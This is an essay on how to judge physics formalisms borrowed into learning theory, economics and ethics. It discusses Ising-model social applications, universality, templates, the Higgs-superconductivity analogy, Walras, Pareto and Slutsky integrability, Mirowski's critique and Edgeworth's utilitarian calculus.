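# How to vet physics formalisms borrowed into learning theory, economics and ethics

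## What is borrowed when a physics formalism is borrowed, and what can justify it

The Ising model is a simplified mathematical description of a magnet. The physicist Wilhelm Lenz worked out its main ingredients in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising published the model in 1925. It consists of a grid of sites, each holding a tiny magnet, or spin, that points up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. From the late 1970s a small group of physicists began applying the methods of statistical physics, including this model, to people. Up and down spins came to represent optimists and pessimists, members of two ethnic groups, or traders who buy and traders who sell. The coupling that lines up neighbouring spins came to represent people's tendency to agree with, or live near, others like themselves.

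*Model templates within and between disciplines* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2016) notes that economics and mathematical biology both took much of their early mathematics from physics. In these cases researchers borrow a formalism, meaning a body of mathematics together with the rules for using it. The result may be a productive analogy, which gives its users a derivation, measurement or method that they did not already have and that holds up in the new field. It may also be a decorative analogy, which could be removed without changing any conclusion that anyone can derive or test. The equations can look equally impressive in both cases, so a reader who wants to judge the borrowing has to ask what was borrowed and what justifies relying on it in the new field.

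### Analogies and templates

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished material analogies from formal ones, and later writers on the subject have kept the distinction. Two subjects are materially analogous when they share properties or causes, and formally analogous when they obey equations of the same form, whatever their objects consist of. An analogy can be both. A weight on a spring and the current in a circuit with a coil and a capacitor are formally analogous because they obey the same equation, though one is mechanical and the other electrical. Sound in air and ripples on a pond are materially analogous because both are disturbances that travel through a medium.

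Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who wrote about computer simulation in the early 2000s, added the idea of a template, an equation or method that researchers reuse across fields and reinterpret in each. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, treats Newton's F = ma as a theoretical template. F can stand for gravity, an electrical force or the pull of a spring, but anyone who uses the equation must still believe in forces. A formal template has only a mathematical meaning, so on this view all the empirical content of an application lies in the mapping from symbols to things. Humphreys argues for this with a model of growing networks, whose equations can be mapped to journal articles that cite each other or to people who meet each other.

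If that is right, the Ising model's success with magnets is no evidence about voters. Knuuttila and Loettgers accept much of this but think it leaves out why researchers choose the Ising model. Their "model template" combines the mathematics with a general idea. In this case, the idea is that many units influence their neighbours, form clusters and can pass together from disorder to order. Herfeld, in *Model Transfer in Science*, a survey of the debate, suspects that no single concept of a template will fit every case, because scientists sometimes transfer only an equation and sometimes much more.

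### Three tools that recur

Much of what other fields borrow from physics comes down to three pieces of mathematics. One is the principle of stationary action. The Lagrangian L is a function of a system's position q, velocity q̇ and time t, and in simple mechanics it equals kinetic energy minus potential energy. The action is its integral over time, S = ∫ L(q, q̇, t) dt. Between a given start and end, the system follows a path for which S is stationary, meaning that a small change of path leaves S the same to first order. With L = ½mq̇² − V(q), this condition yields Newton's law, mq̈ = −dV/dq. A stationary action can be a saddle point rather than a minimum, so the principle does not support the claim that nature economises. Every second-order equation of motion for a single variable follows from some Lagrangian, so saying that a market obeys a stationary-action principle has little content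 until somebody specifies L and measures what goes into it.

The Boltzmann distribution gives the probability that a system exchanging heat with its surroundings is in state s as p(s) = exp(−E(s)/T)/Z, where E(s) is the energy of the state and T is the temperature in units of energy. The partition function Z is the sum of exp(−E/T) over all possible states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists also use Z to calculate the free energy, F = −T log Z, whose derivatives yield the average energy, the magnetisation and the specific heat. Adding up Z term by term quickly becomes impractical, because a grid of N spins has 2^N states, or about 10^30 for a hundred spins. In physics, contact with a large reservoir of heat explains why the formula holds. Outside physics, the formula alone establishes nothing, because any distribution without zero probabilities can be written in this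 form by defining E(s) as −T log p(s).

The remaining tool is symmetry. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous transformation that leaves the action unchanged has a corresponding quantity that stays constant as the system moves. In the simplest case, where shifting q by any small amount leaves L unchanged, the conserved quantity is the momentum, Q = ∂L/∂q̇. Similarly, energy is conserved when shifting time leaves L unchanged. The theorem requires a continuous transformation and equations of motion that come from an action. The Ising model also has a symmetry, since flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged when there is no external field, but the flip is not continuous, so Noether's theorem assigns it no conserved quantity. Inferring a conservation law from a symmetry in economics or ethics therefore also requires an action.

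### What crosses over

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1969 that sharply segregated neighbourhoods can arise even when residents have only a mild preference for neighbours of their own group. In 2007 the physicists Dietrich Stauffer and Sorin Solomon modelled segregation with the Ising model, which Schelling had not used. Their version clearly shows that a model can share the mathematics of a physical theory without sharing its interpretation or the grounds for trusting it.

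The mathematics is almost the same as in physics. Members of groups A and B occupy a square grid as up and down spins, each with four neighbours, and the probability that a resident moves depends exponentially on the difference between the numbers of A and B neighbours, divided by a parameter that replaces temperature. This parameter is now interpreted as "tolerance", and below a critical tolerance the two groups separate completely. The physical grounds for trusting the equations do not carry over, because a city is not in contact with a reservoir of tolerance as a magnet is with a reservoir of heat. Knuuttila and Loettgers make the same point about the model's social uses in general. They note that anything that interacts can be treated as a spin, but that it is unclear what would correspond to a heat bath, a temperature or a partition function.

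A borrowed formalism can be justified in its new field in several ways. The most familiar is a shared cause. Augustin Fresnel took light to be a wave in a fluid, the ether, and if that had been true, the mathematics of fluid waves would have applied to light for the same reason that it applies to water. Universality can justify a transfer between systems whose microscopic causes differ. It is the fact that physically different systems behave identically near a critical point because their details drop out at large scales. A researcher can also justify an equation by deriving it again from the new field's own assumptions. Without any of these justifications, a formalism may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need evidence of their own.

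### Universality, inside physics and outside it

Knuuttila and Loettgers trace the Ising model's history to find out which of these grounds it has. With no external field, the model's energy is E = −J Σ SᵢSⱼ, where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and a positive J means that neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. Ising solved the one-dimensional case, found no phase transition and wrongly concluded that there would be none in two or three dimensions either. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional case exactly. Below a critical temperature of 2.269 J/k, where k is Boltzmann's constant, the spins line up spontaneously, and close to that temperature the specific heat grows without limit. The agreement with measurements on real magnets was puzzling because Lenz and Ising had not arrived at the model by taking a well-understood magnet and leaving out the unimportant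 details. Nobody in the 1920s understood magnets well enough to know which details those were.

As a magnet warms towards its critical temperature Tc, its magnetisation M shrinks as a power of the remaining temperature difference, M ~ |T − Tc|^β. In the two-dimensional Ising model, β is 1/8. Other quantities follow power laws with their own exponents. Experimenters found that very different materials, including some magnets and fluids, share the same exponents, and physicists had sorted them into universality classes before anyone could explain why such classes exist.

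The explanation came with the renormalization group, a method from around 1970 for comparing a system with itself at different scales. One version groups the spins into blocks of nine and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way the majority points, which makes the grid coarser by a factor of three. Repeating this step makes the grid more random above Tc and more uniform below it. Exactly at Tc, the mixture of large and small clusters stays the same from round to round, and the procedure has reached a fixed point. Systems with different microscopic energies lose those differences as the steps are repeated and end at the same fixed point, so they have the same exponents. Only a few properties still matter, chiefly the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that becomes ordered.

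This justifies physicists in moving the Ising model between physical systems. In the lattice gas, +1 marks a site with an atom and −1 an empty site, and the calculated behaviour again agrees with experiments on gases and liquids. But the justification holds only near a critical point, where the change between phases is continuous. Universality does not apply to water boiling in a kettle, which changes abruptly from liquid to vapour.

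Knuuttila and Loettgers find no argument of this kind for the social versions, and they conclude that the segregation model "merely reproduced the assumed herding behaviour". To construct such an argument, a researcher would need social counterparts of the specific heat, the susceptibility (how strongly the magnetisation responds to an outside field) and the correlation length (how far apart two spins can be and still tend to agree), and data good enough to measure exponents.

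Their other case comes from monthly surveys in which people say whether they expect the economy to do well, badly or neither. Each person gets a value a of +1, 0 or −1, and the energy is E = J Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)², so neighbours who agree add nothing and an optimist beside a pessimist adds 4J. The model matches the fluctuations in the survey when J equals 1.68, its critical value. This is weak support because the survey measures people's expectations, not how strongly they copy each other, so it cannot confirm the value of J. Nothing in the model explains why a population should be exactly at the critical point.

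The share of optimists minus the share of pessimists looks like an obvious counterpart of magnetisation, so Knuuttila and Loettgers' complaint that the social applications have none seems too strong. The missing exponents are a more serious gap, because physicists first grouped magnets and fluids into one class by their measured exponents.

There are replies to such criticism. Stauffer and Solomon predicted from their tolerance parameter that a polarised city could become mixed quite abruptly after small changes such as school integration or financial rewards. Knuuttila and Loettgers doubt that anyone should take this prediction very seriously, but someone could at least check it. The economist Steven Durlauf credits the physicists with drawing attention to peer groups and role models, which the standard picture of individuals maximising their own utility had neglected. Knuuttila and Loettgers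 themselves cite an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts on how people choose songs as some evidence that social influence can make a fashion take off suddenly, though they ask how general such cases are.

A scientific realist, who takes a theory's success as a sign that it is roughly true, could argue that if one template keeps succeeding in unrelated fields, the systems may share a structure, even if no one has a renormalization argument to show it. The best evidence for this comes from neuroscience. Since 2006 researchers have fitted Ising-type models to recordings from the retina and the cortex, and have found that interactions between pairs of neurons account for most of the collective firing in small groups of cells. These models succeeded without any appeal to universality. But they are trusted because the neuroscientists estimated the couplings from their own recordings and then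 checked the models against patterns they had not used in the fit, and the social models lack such measurements.

Economists tend to object that a model in which the details of individuals make no difference doesn't explain why individuals behave as they do. Knuuttila and Loettgers answer that it is misplaced to demand this of renormalization arguments, which explain large-scale behaviour without tracing microscopic causes. But the economists' demand looks reasonable in a field where nobody has such an argument.

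### Deriving the equation again

Humphreys' own standard for a justified transfer asks for neither universality nor resemblance. Every template follows from certain construction assumptions, and a transfer is justified when those assumptions hold in the new field. The Lotka–Volterra equations show how this works. They describe a prey population x and a predator population y:

dx/dt = (a − by)x, dy/dt = (−c + dx)y.

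The Lotka-Volterra equations follow from four assumptions. Left alone, x grows in proportion to its size and y shrinks in proportion to its size; when they interact, y lowers the growth rate of x, and x lowers the rate at which y declines. None of these assumptions is specific to animals. In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin arrived at equations of the same form for the employment rate and labour's share of national income. High employment pushes wages up, higher wages cut into profits and investment, and employment falls again. Goodwin noted the likeness to predators and prey, but built the equations from economic assumptions, with coefficients that depend on further economic variables. Humphreys therefore denies that the template was transferred, though Goodwin's successors did gain solution techniques and approximations from biology.

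Checking assumptions also protects against the common mistake of inferring a mechanism from the shape of a curve. In the network model, new nodes are more likely to link to nodes that already have many links (preferential attachment), and the number of links per node ends up following a power law. Many other processes also produce power laws, so a power law in the data is poor evidence for preferential attachment. Sidney Redner tested the assumption directly in 2005 on more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* and found that it held for papers with up to a hundred citations.

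Whether a transfer is justified is a separate question from whether it happens. Herfeld objects that Humphreys' account overlooks the receiving field's commitments, such as economists' attachment to equilibrium, which can lead it to reject a usable template. *Model Transfer and Universal Patterns* (2022) explains successful transfers by an overlap between two fields in the criteria they use to validate models. This may well explain why transfers happen, but it doesn't show that they are justified, because two fields can share a lax criterion, such as a good fit to a curve, and so accept a transfer they should reject.

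### Migration and imperialism

A model can enter a new field as a claim about what that field contains, or only as mathematics that needs a new interpretation. Bradley and Thébault (2019), in *Models on the Move*, call the first imperialism and the second migration, and hold that they must meet different standards. Their example of imperialism is geographical economics, which explains the growth of cities by firms weighing transport costs against competition for workers. It treats firms and workers as the same kind of optimising agent as elsewhere in economics, so the transfer depends on people really optimising when they choose where to live. In a migration, such as when physicists model trade on colliding gas molecules, nobody claims that the old and new objects are alike.

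Since the objects differ, the original justifications for the model's simplifications no longer apply. A physicist may assume that gas molecules collide only in pairs, because triple collisions are rare at ordinary densities. Traders have no density in that sense. Bradley and Thébault call the assumption that traders deal only in pairs a counterpart idealisation, and say that it needs "re-sanctioning", a fresh justification in the new setting. One such justification might be that every deal among many parties can be broken down into deals between two.

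They find a more successful case in historical linguistics. Biologists had built statistical models that reconstruct where a virus outbreak began from the genes and locations of present-day samples. In 2012 Remco Bouckaert and colleagues applied such a model to 103 ancient and modern Indo-European languages, treating the gain and loss of related words like genetic mutation. Borrowed words could distort the results, since a language can take words from one it does not descend from, as English took thousands from French. Bouckaert's team removed known loanwords from the data and ran simulations to show that moderate levels of undetected borrowing would not make the method unreliable. As a test, they used the model to locate the homeland of the Romance languages, and the result was Rome. For Indo-European as a whole, the results strongly favoured Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, over the steppe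 north of the Black Sea. Paul Heggarty, a linguist who had criticised earlier work of this kind, accepted the treatment of borrowing. Justifying that one assumption for languages did not settle where Indo-European began, however. Studies of ancient DNA have since shown a large migration out of the steppe, and the argument about the homeland has continued.

Bradley and Thébault draw four rules from such cases. Researchers who import a model must identify its counterpart idealisations and justify them. Sceptics should not reject a model merely because its old justification no longer applies. The work needs people trained in the receiving field, who know its unwritten practices. But conflict with those practices should not automatically rule out a model, since a field with little quantitative tradition may have no good way to judge a quantitative model.

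Houkes (2023), in *Embedding and customizing templates in cross-disciplinary modeling*, examines how researchers who import a template get it accepted in a new field. A template brings concepts that can conflict with what researchers in the receiving field believe about their subject. Houkes uses Justin Price's terms "conceptual pressure" for this conflict and "landing zone" for the first system in the new field to which the template applies. Houkes describes two ways to reduce the pressure. Conceptual embedding restates the template's assumptions in the receiving field's own terms, and customisation develops the template into a family of models that cover more and more of what researchers in the field care about.

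In 1951 the ecologist J. G. Skellam used equations for diffusing and reacting substances to describe populations that spread and breed. The simplest is ∂u/∂t = d∇²u + ru, where u is population density, d the rate of diffusion and r the rate of growth. The equation matters to conservation because it predicts that a population with lethal surroundings will die out if its habitat is too small, since growth inside cannot make up for losses at the edge. For a long strip, the critical width is π√(d/r). Skellam justified treating animal movement as random on biological grounds, because most animals can travel much farther than they can perceive, so the sum of many purposeful local movements is hard to tell from random drift. Skellam also adapted the mathematics in stages, starting with pure diffusion, then adding growth, and then treating populations that breed in separate generations.

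Skellam's remark about perception is a re-sanctioning in Bradley and Thébault's sense, because an ecologist could measure the two ranges. Embedding can take much less work. A writer who only redescribes an imported assumption in local vocabulary lowers resistance to the model without giving anyone a reason to believe it. Houkes also admits that studies of transfer have concentrated on successes, and that nobody can credit these strategies with the success until someone has checked whether failed transfers used them too.

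### The Higgs mechanism: a purely formal analogy that worked

Usefulness in suggesting hypotheses contributed to one of the great successes of twentieth-century physics, though it sounds like the weakest of the grounds for borrowing a formalism. Around 1960, particle physicists held two beliefs that hindered a theory of the weak nuclear force. They thought that force-carrying particles had to be massless in theories with a gauge symmetry, the freedom to change the reference frame separately at each point without changing anything observable. They also thought that spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a system's lowest-energy state lacks a symmetry that its equations have, had to produce massless particles of another kind. Experiments had found no sign of these other particles.

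Superconductors, metals that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, seemed to contradict both beliefs. A magnetic field penetrates only a short way into a superconductor, as though the photon had acquired mass. *Lecture about the Recent Nobel Prize* (2009) traces the idea from Yoichiro Nambu's work on superconductivity through an argument by Philip Anderson to three papers of 1964, which Peter Higgs, the pair Robert Brout and François Englert, and the trio Tom Kibble, Gerald Guralnik and Carl Hagen wrote separately, and describes the credit for it as contentious. Fraser, in *The non-miraculous success of formal analogies in quantum theories*, sets out how the parts of the older Ginzburg–Landau theory of superconductors correspond to those of the Higgs model:

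| Superconductor | Higgs model |
|---|---|
| Collective wave function of the superconducting electrons, ψ | Scalar field, φ |
| Free energy | Lagrangian |
| a\|ψ\|² + (b/2)\|ψ\|⁴ | μ²\|φ\|² + λ\|φ\|⁴ |
| Photon with an effective mass | Massive W and Z particles |
| Temperature | Nothing |

When a is negative, the free energy is lowest at |ψ|² = −a/b rather than at zero. Likewise, when μ² is negative, the potential is lowest at |φ|² = −μ²/2λ. The match is exact but fairly easy to obtain, because in both theories physicists expand a quantity in powers of ψ or φ, drop the odd powers to respect the symmetry, and stop at the fourth power, the lowest that allows the symmetry to break. Fraser concludes that the likeness owes more to this shared method of approximation than to any deep resemblance between metals and the vacuum.

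The last row of the table matters most. A superconductor breaks its symmetry at a particular time, because someone cools it, and regains the symmetry when it warms. Fraser and Koberinski (2016), in *The Higgs mechanism and superconductivity*, argue that nothing in the Higgs model corresponds to this process. If they are right, the popular story that particles gain mass by "eating" something does not describe an event. Physicists do describe the early universe as cooling through such a transition, but Fraser argues that they do so by adding a heat bath to the theory, and so describe a different system from the one in the Higgs model. *Superconductivity, Broken Gauge Symmetry, and the Higgs Mechanism* (2019) points out that the coupling that gives quarks and electrons their mass also has no counterpart in superconductors.

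So physicists borrowed the mathematics without its physical interpretation. Fraser argues that the analogy still helped because the obstacle was a mistake about which models are mathematically possible, and a formal analogy is enough to correct that kind of mistake. The analogy also gave physicists something to picture. In *Formal analogies in the development of electromagnetism and the Higgs model*, Fraser compares this with James Clerk Maxwell's use of an imaginary fluid, which he called "merely a collection of imaginary properties", to work out the equations of electricity. Evidence that the Higgs model is true of the world came much later from particle physics itself, when physicists detected the W and Z particles in 1983 and a particle consistent with the Higgs boson in 2012.

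Fraser presents the case as a counterexample to the realist argument that science's success would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. What the theory of superconductors gets right about metals cannot explain why its mathematical form worked for particles. Realists might reply that formal analogy is an unreliable method and this was a lucky guess, or that the shared mathematics reveals a new kind of physical structure that nobody can yet describe. Fraser thinks the first reply fails because the success has an explanation, and that the second would first need someone to describe the new structure.

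The objection that a borrowed formalism succeeded by luck is stronger when the formalism is applied outside physics. Fraser's other likely examples, such as Feynman diagrams and the renormalization group, all moved between particle physics and condensed matter physics, which have closely related mathematics and experiments precise enough to expose a bad guess. Superconductors also helped to answer an unusually modest question, whether a certain kind of model could exist. The claim that voters behave like spins is about actual voters, and a formal analogy cannot support it without evidence about them.

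## Mechanics in early economics and ethics

Economists described people in the language of physics a century before anyone modelled voters as spins. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons in England and Léon Walras in Switzerland rebuilt the theory of prices around marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a person gets from a little more of a good. They needed the calculus of maxima, which had had its great successes in mechanics, and they readily compared the two fields. In 1892 the American economist Irving Fisher remarked in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices* that almost every writer on economics compared it with mechanics.

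### Fisher's table and Walras's balance

Most of these comparisons were loose. Fisher wrote the correspondence out term by term:

| Mechanics | Economics |
|---|---|
| Particle | Individual |
| Space | Commodity |
| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Work | Disutility |
| Energy | Utility |
| Equilibrium where net energy is greatest | Equilibrium where net utility is greatest |

An individual's position is the list of quantities they consume. Along the axis for each good, marginal utility pushes outward, and the disutility of producing the good or paying for it pushes back. The person stops where the two cancel. Since the sacrifice of buying one more unit is proportional to its price, marginal utilities at that point are proportional to prices, which is how price came to take the place of force in the analogy with physics. Utility minus disutility is at a maximum there. Fisher noted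 that subtracting utility from disutility instead gives a minimum, which matches the usual statement in physics that potential energy is at a minimum in equilibrium.

One part of the table fails because it depends on the choice of units. Fisher adds marginal utilities as a physicist adds forces, and treats the resulting arrow as the direction in which the person's utility would rise fastest. That works in space because a metre is the same length along every axis. But bread and wine have no common unit, so measuring the wine in bottles instead of litres makes the arrow point to a different mixture of the two. The balance along each separate axis holds in any units, and the theory of prices requires only that balance.

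Walras (1909), in *Économique et Mécanique*, addressed mathematicians who denied that satisfaction can be measured. Suppose a trader exchanges good A for good B. Let r be the marginal utility of each good, v its exchange value and dq a small change in the quantity held. At the point of greatest satisfaction, a small trade brings no gain, so r_a dq_a + r_b dq_b = 0. The goods exchanged have equal value, so v_a dq_a + v_b dq_b = 0. Together these give r_b/r_a = v_b/v_a. Walras compared this with the steelyard, a balance with unequal arms, where a small tilt does no net work and the forces are inversely proportional to the lengths of the arms. The only difference he admitted was that anybody can check weights and lengths, while needs are private.

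In Walras's own equations, the steelyard and the trader share a first-order condition, but they also differ in whether there is a maximum. The forces on the steelyard are constant, so once the beam balances, any small tilt leaves its energy unchanged, and the energy has no maximum. The trader's utility has a maximum only because of a further assumption, with no counterpart in the steelyard, that marginal utility falls as consumption rises.

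In a 1901 letter that Walras printed as an appendix, the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that a satisfaction is a magnitude but not a measurable one. A person can prefer one satisfaction to another but cannot meaningfully call it twice as great. Temperature was similar before thermodynamics supplied an absolute scale. People defined it by the expansion of mercury, but any function that always increased with that expansion would have served equally well. Walras could therefore put an arbitrary function into his premises, as long as it dropped out of the conclusions. A conclusion that still contained it would depend on a convention, which would make it uninteresting, though not false.

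The price equation passes because replacing utility with any increasing function of it multiplies r_a and r_b by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Poincaré had more doubts about the assumption that people are infinitely clear-sighted, which he compared to neglecting friction in mechanics. He also said he knew no way to compare the satisfactions of two people.

### When a field has a potential

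The mathematics of energy also has a condition that Fisher's table leaves out. Let a force in the plane have components F_x and F_y. It has a potential if there is a function U such that F_x = ∂U/∂x and F_y = ∂U/∂y. Then

∂F_x/∂y = ∂F_y/∂x,

because both sides equal ∂²U/∂x∂y. In a region without holes, matching cross-derivatives are also enough to guarantee that U exists. The force (y, x) passes, with U = xy. The force (−y, x) fails, since its cross-derivatives are −1 and 1. It drives a particle round the origin, and each lap of a circle of radius 1 adds 2π units of work, so nobody can assign a definite energy to each point.

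The counterpart in economics is whether a utility function exists, a question economists call integrability. It came up in connection with Vilfredo Pareto, Walras's successor at Lausanne. According to *Pareto's mechanical dream*, a study of his method, no economist of the period tried harder to turn the vague advice to imitate mechanics into a precise programme. In a 1906 textbook, Pareto stopped trying to measure utility and started from indifference lines, which join bundles of goods that a person finds equally good. If small changes dx and dy in the amounts of two goods leave the person indifferent, then A dx + B dy = 0, where A/B is the rate at which the person will swap one good for the other. An observer could in principle measure that rate.

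The mathematician Vito Volterra reviewed the book warmly in *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto* (1906), but pressed Pareto on the step from two goods to three. With two goods there is always a factor that turns A dx + B dy into the change of some function F, and there are infinitely many such factors, so the measurements never single out one utility function. With three goods there may be no such factor. For A dx + B dy + C dz = 0 to describe surfaces of indifference, the coefficients must satisfy

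A(∂C/∂y − ∂B/∂z) + B(∂A/∂z − ∂C/∂x) + C(∂B/∂x − ∂A/∂y) = 0.

If A = y, B = z and C = x, the left side is −(x + y + z), which is never zero for positive quantities. A consumer with these rates of exchange could accept a series of small swaps, being indifferent to each one, and end up with less of every good, so no utility function describes their preferences.

Volterra acknowledged that Pareto had treated the point in an earlier article, using a method that reminded him of physicists' reasoning about closed cycles of energy, and wished the book had repeated that treatment. Pareto replied within months with a theory in which pleasure depends on the order in which a person consumes things. The analogy with physics seems to have misled him. He treated the path along which work is done as the order of consumption, but the condition concerns whether a person's rates of exchange at different bundles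 are consistent with one another, regardless of that order.

### The Slutsky matrix and its tests

In 1915 the economist Eugen Slutsky derived a form of the condition that applies to what people buy. Let x_i be a consumer's demand for good i, p_j the price of good j and m the consumer's income. The entries of the Slutsky matrix are

S_ij = ∂x_i/∂p_j + x_j ∂x_i/∂m.

The first term is the direct effect of a rise in the price of j on purchases of i. The second adds back the income the consumer would need to afford the old bundle, so S_ij measures the response to a compensated price change. If the consumer maximises a utility function within a budget, then S_ij = S_ji. A compensated rise of a penny in the price of tea changes coffee purchases by as much as the same rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. Paul Samuelson gave the converse in 1950. If the matrix is symmetric and negative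 semidefinite, the demands could have come from maximising some utility function. Negative semidefiniteness means, among other things, that a compensated price rise cannot increase demand for the good itself.

Cobb-Douglas utility, U = x₁^a x₂^(1−a) with a between 0 and 1, gives an easy check. The consumer spends the fraction a of income on the first good and the rest on the second, so x₁ = am/p₁ and x₂ = (1−a)m/p₂. Neither demand depends on the other good's price, which leaves only the income terms:

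S₁₂ = 0 + [(1−a)m/p₂](a/p₁) = a(1−a)m/(p₁p₂)

S₂₁ = 0 + [am/p₁][(1−a)/p₂] = a(1−a)m/(p₁p₂).

The two agree, as they must with only two goods, because symmetry then follows if the consumer spends the whole budget and doubling all prices and income does not change what the consumer buys. This is Volterra's point about two goods in another form. Symmetry can fail only when there are at least three goods, so only then is it a claim about consumers that data can refute.

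Preston (2000) notes that household survey data often violate Slutsky symmetry. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) asked whether the theory of the individual was wrong or was being wrongly applied to whole households. Using Canadian expenditure surveys, they rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. They also rejected income pooling, the assumption that it makes no difference which partner receives the money.

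Their explanation is that a couple has two utility functions and some way of settling conflicts between them. The only assumption is that the outcome is efficient, so that neither partner could be better off without making the other worse off. The couple then acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the two utilities, with a weight μ that may itself depend on prices and income. A price change has its usual effect and can also shift μ, which moves all the purchases along a single direction. The couple's matrix is therefore the sum of a symmetric matrix and a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. Browning and Chiappori did not reject this weaker pattern for couples.

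Failing to reject a hypothesis is weaker evidence than confirming it, and the pattern for couples is easier to satisfy than full symmetry. It rules out nothing unless the survey distinguishes at least five goods. *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (Varian, 1990) adds that in any such test a statistically significant departure from maximisation may be economically trivial, so economists should measure how much consumers lose by it. Even so, the contrast between singles and couples is hard to explain as an accident of the mathematics. A condition like the one physicists use to check whether a force has a potential helped economists discover that they had been modelling couples as if they were one person.

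### Mirowski's charge

In *More Heat Than Light* (1989), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski argued that the founders of this theory had copied the energy physics of their day without understanding it. On his account, they left out the conservation principle that made the physics work. In a conservative mechanical system, kinetic and potential energy add up to a constant. If utility takes the place of potential energy, the sum of utility and income or spending should also be constant, even though utility and money have different units. According to *More Light and Less Heat* (Hands 1992), Mirowski also concluded that utility would not depend on the order of consumption and that consuming something could never change anyone's tastes. He thought that economists had kept integrability at the margins of their subject because taking it seriously would have exposed these problems.

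Economists responded sharply to Mirowski's book. Hal Varian defended Samuelson against it in a 1991 review, and Kevin Hoover titled his review that year "Mirowski's Screed". Among the replies that de Marchi (1993) collected in *Non-natural Social Science*, Avi Cohen accepted some of Mirowski's history but said the claim that a missing conservation law is a fatal flaw was greatly overstated. One reason to agree with Cohen is that conservation of energy is a statement about motion, and the basic theory of consumer choice has no equation of motion. The theory describes where a person stops, much as one might describe where a marble comes to rest in a bowl. Finding that point requires a potential, or at least a ranking of positions, but no kinetic energy.

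Hands grants that early economists wanted to imitate energy physics but shows that they could not have done so completely. For prices to be a force field in the strict sense, they would have to equal the derivatives of utility, so that ∂p_i/∂x_j = ∂p_j/∂x_i, where p_i is the price at which a consumer with a fixed income would buy a given bundle. Slutsky symmetry is weaker, since it requires prices only to be proportional to the derivatives of utility, by a factor that can vary from bundle to bundle. The difference is observable. Someone who satisfied both conditions would respond to a ten per cent rise in income by buying ten per cent more of everything, but the statistician Ernst Engel had already found in 1857 that poorer families spend a larger share of their budget on food.

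Hands connects this gap with two later disappointments. Samuelson had hoped that if a market was known to be stable, economists could predict which way its prices would move after a disturbance, but stability is not enough in general. In the 1970s theorists also showed that the standard assumptions about individuals place almost no restrictions on a market's total demand, so the market may have several equilibria or unstable ones. If the stronger condition held for the market as a whole, prices would climb towards the top of a potential and these problems would disappear. Mirowski was right that something was missing, but it was a potential for the market rather than a conserved quantity. His criticism works against anyone who offers the resemblance to physics as a reason to believe in utility. It does not undermine the Slutsky conditions, because they follow from maximisation within a budget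 and depend on the evidence about purchases.

### Samuelson's warning

Samuelson, one of Mirowski's main targets, had himself complained about such borrowing in his 1970 Nobel lecture. He called it pathetic when an economist or a retired engineer tries to force analogies between concepts in physics and economics. He said he had refereed too many papers that tried to find an economic counterpart to entropy or energy, and he dismissed the "law of conservation of purchasing power" as nonsense.

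Yet the lecture was called "Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics", and in it Samuelson compared a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs with a thermodynamic system, in which the wage is related to labour as pressure is to volume. He could do this consistently because he derived the relation again from the firm's own problem. Let π be the greatest profit that the firm can make at input prices w. A small rise in w_i costs the firm that rise times the quantity v_i that it buys, so v_i = −∂π/∂w_i, and therefore

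∂v_i/∂w_j = ∂v_j/∂w_i.

The Maxwell relations of thermodynamics, which link quantities such as pressure and entropy, come from the same step. The physicists' condition holds exactly for the firm, with no compensation for lost income, because the firm maximises an amount of money and has no fixed budget. The transfer meets Humphreys' standard for templates because the assumptions behind the mathematics hold in the new field, and the standard doesn't require anything in the firm to resemble heat.

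### From greatest energy to greatest happiness

Fisher kept ethics out of his theory of prices. He observed that such a theory never needs to compare one person's utility with another's, and he left that comparison to others.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth wanted a utilitarian ethics as well as a theory of exchange. Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total happiness, so he needed to compare one person's happiness with another's.

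Edgeworth hypothesized that every pleasure is accompanied by a physical energy that measures it. He then cited two results from mechanics. By Bertrand's theorem, when sudden impulses set a machine in motion, its parts move off with the greatest total energy that the impulses and the construction allow. By Lagrange's principle, particles move so that the action, which he described as energy added up over time, is a maximum. Edgeworth compared this with pleasure added up over time, the goal of rational action, and looked forward to a "Mécanique Sociale" to stand beside celestial mechanics. Jevons, reviewing the book, was surprised by how fearlessly Edgeworth used mathematical physics "to illustrate, if not solve," such problems.

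A footnote weakens the comparison considerably. Edgeworth explains that "maximum" in the book can also mean stationary, or even appear where a reader would expect "minimum", partly because he finds the word suggestive. In physics the action need only be stationary, but a utilitarian needs a true maximum, because a stationary total of happiness might be the smallest one possible.

The book's lasting contribution to economics does not need the physics. When two people bargain over quantities x and y, with utilities P and Π, they can go on making deals that benefit both until they reach the contract curve, where

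(∂P/∂x)(∂Π/∂y) − (∂P/∂y)(∂Π/∂x) = 0.

Edgeworth derived this equation in several ways, most of which use only the directions in which each party is willing to move. The derivation he considered the most philosophical treats the bargainers as a system that maximises pleasure-energy, and it leads to the same curve. The mechanics is decorative here, because removing that derivation would not lose any result.

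The analogy with mechanics matters more in the ethics. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) argues that Edgeworth was trying to make utilitarianism an exact science, founded on evolutionary biology and on psychophysics, the study of how sensation varies with stimulus. This is a fair defence against the charge that he was only using a metaphor. Edgeworth did propose a unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive, and he counted these units over intensity, time and number of people. But he called their equality a first principle that nobody can prove, and admitted that atoms of pleasure are hard to tell apart.

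Without such a unit, the sum fails Poincaré's test. Suppose one arrangement gives two people utilities of 4 and 4, and another gives them 9 and 0. The second has the larger total, 9 against 8. Taking square roots leaves each person's own preferences unchanged, but the first arrangement now has the larger total, 4 against 3.

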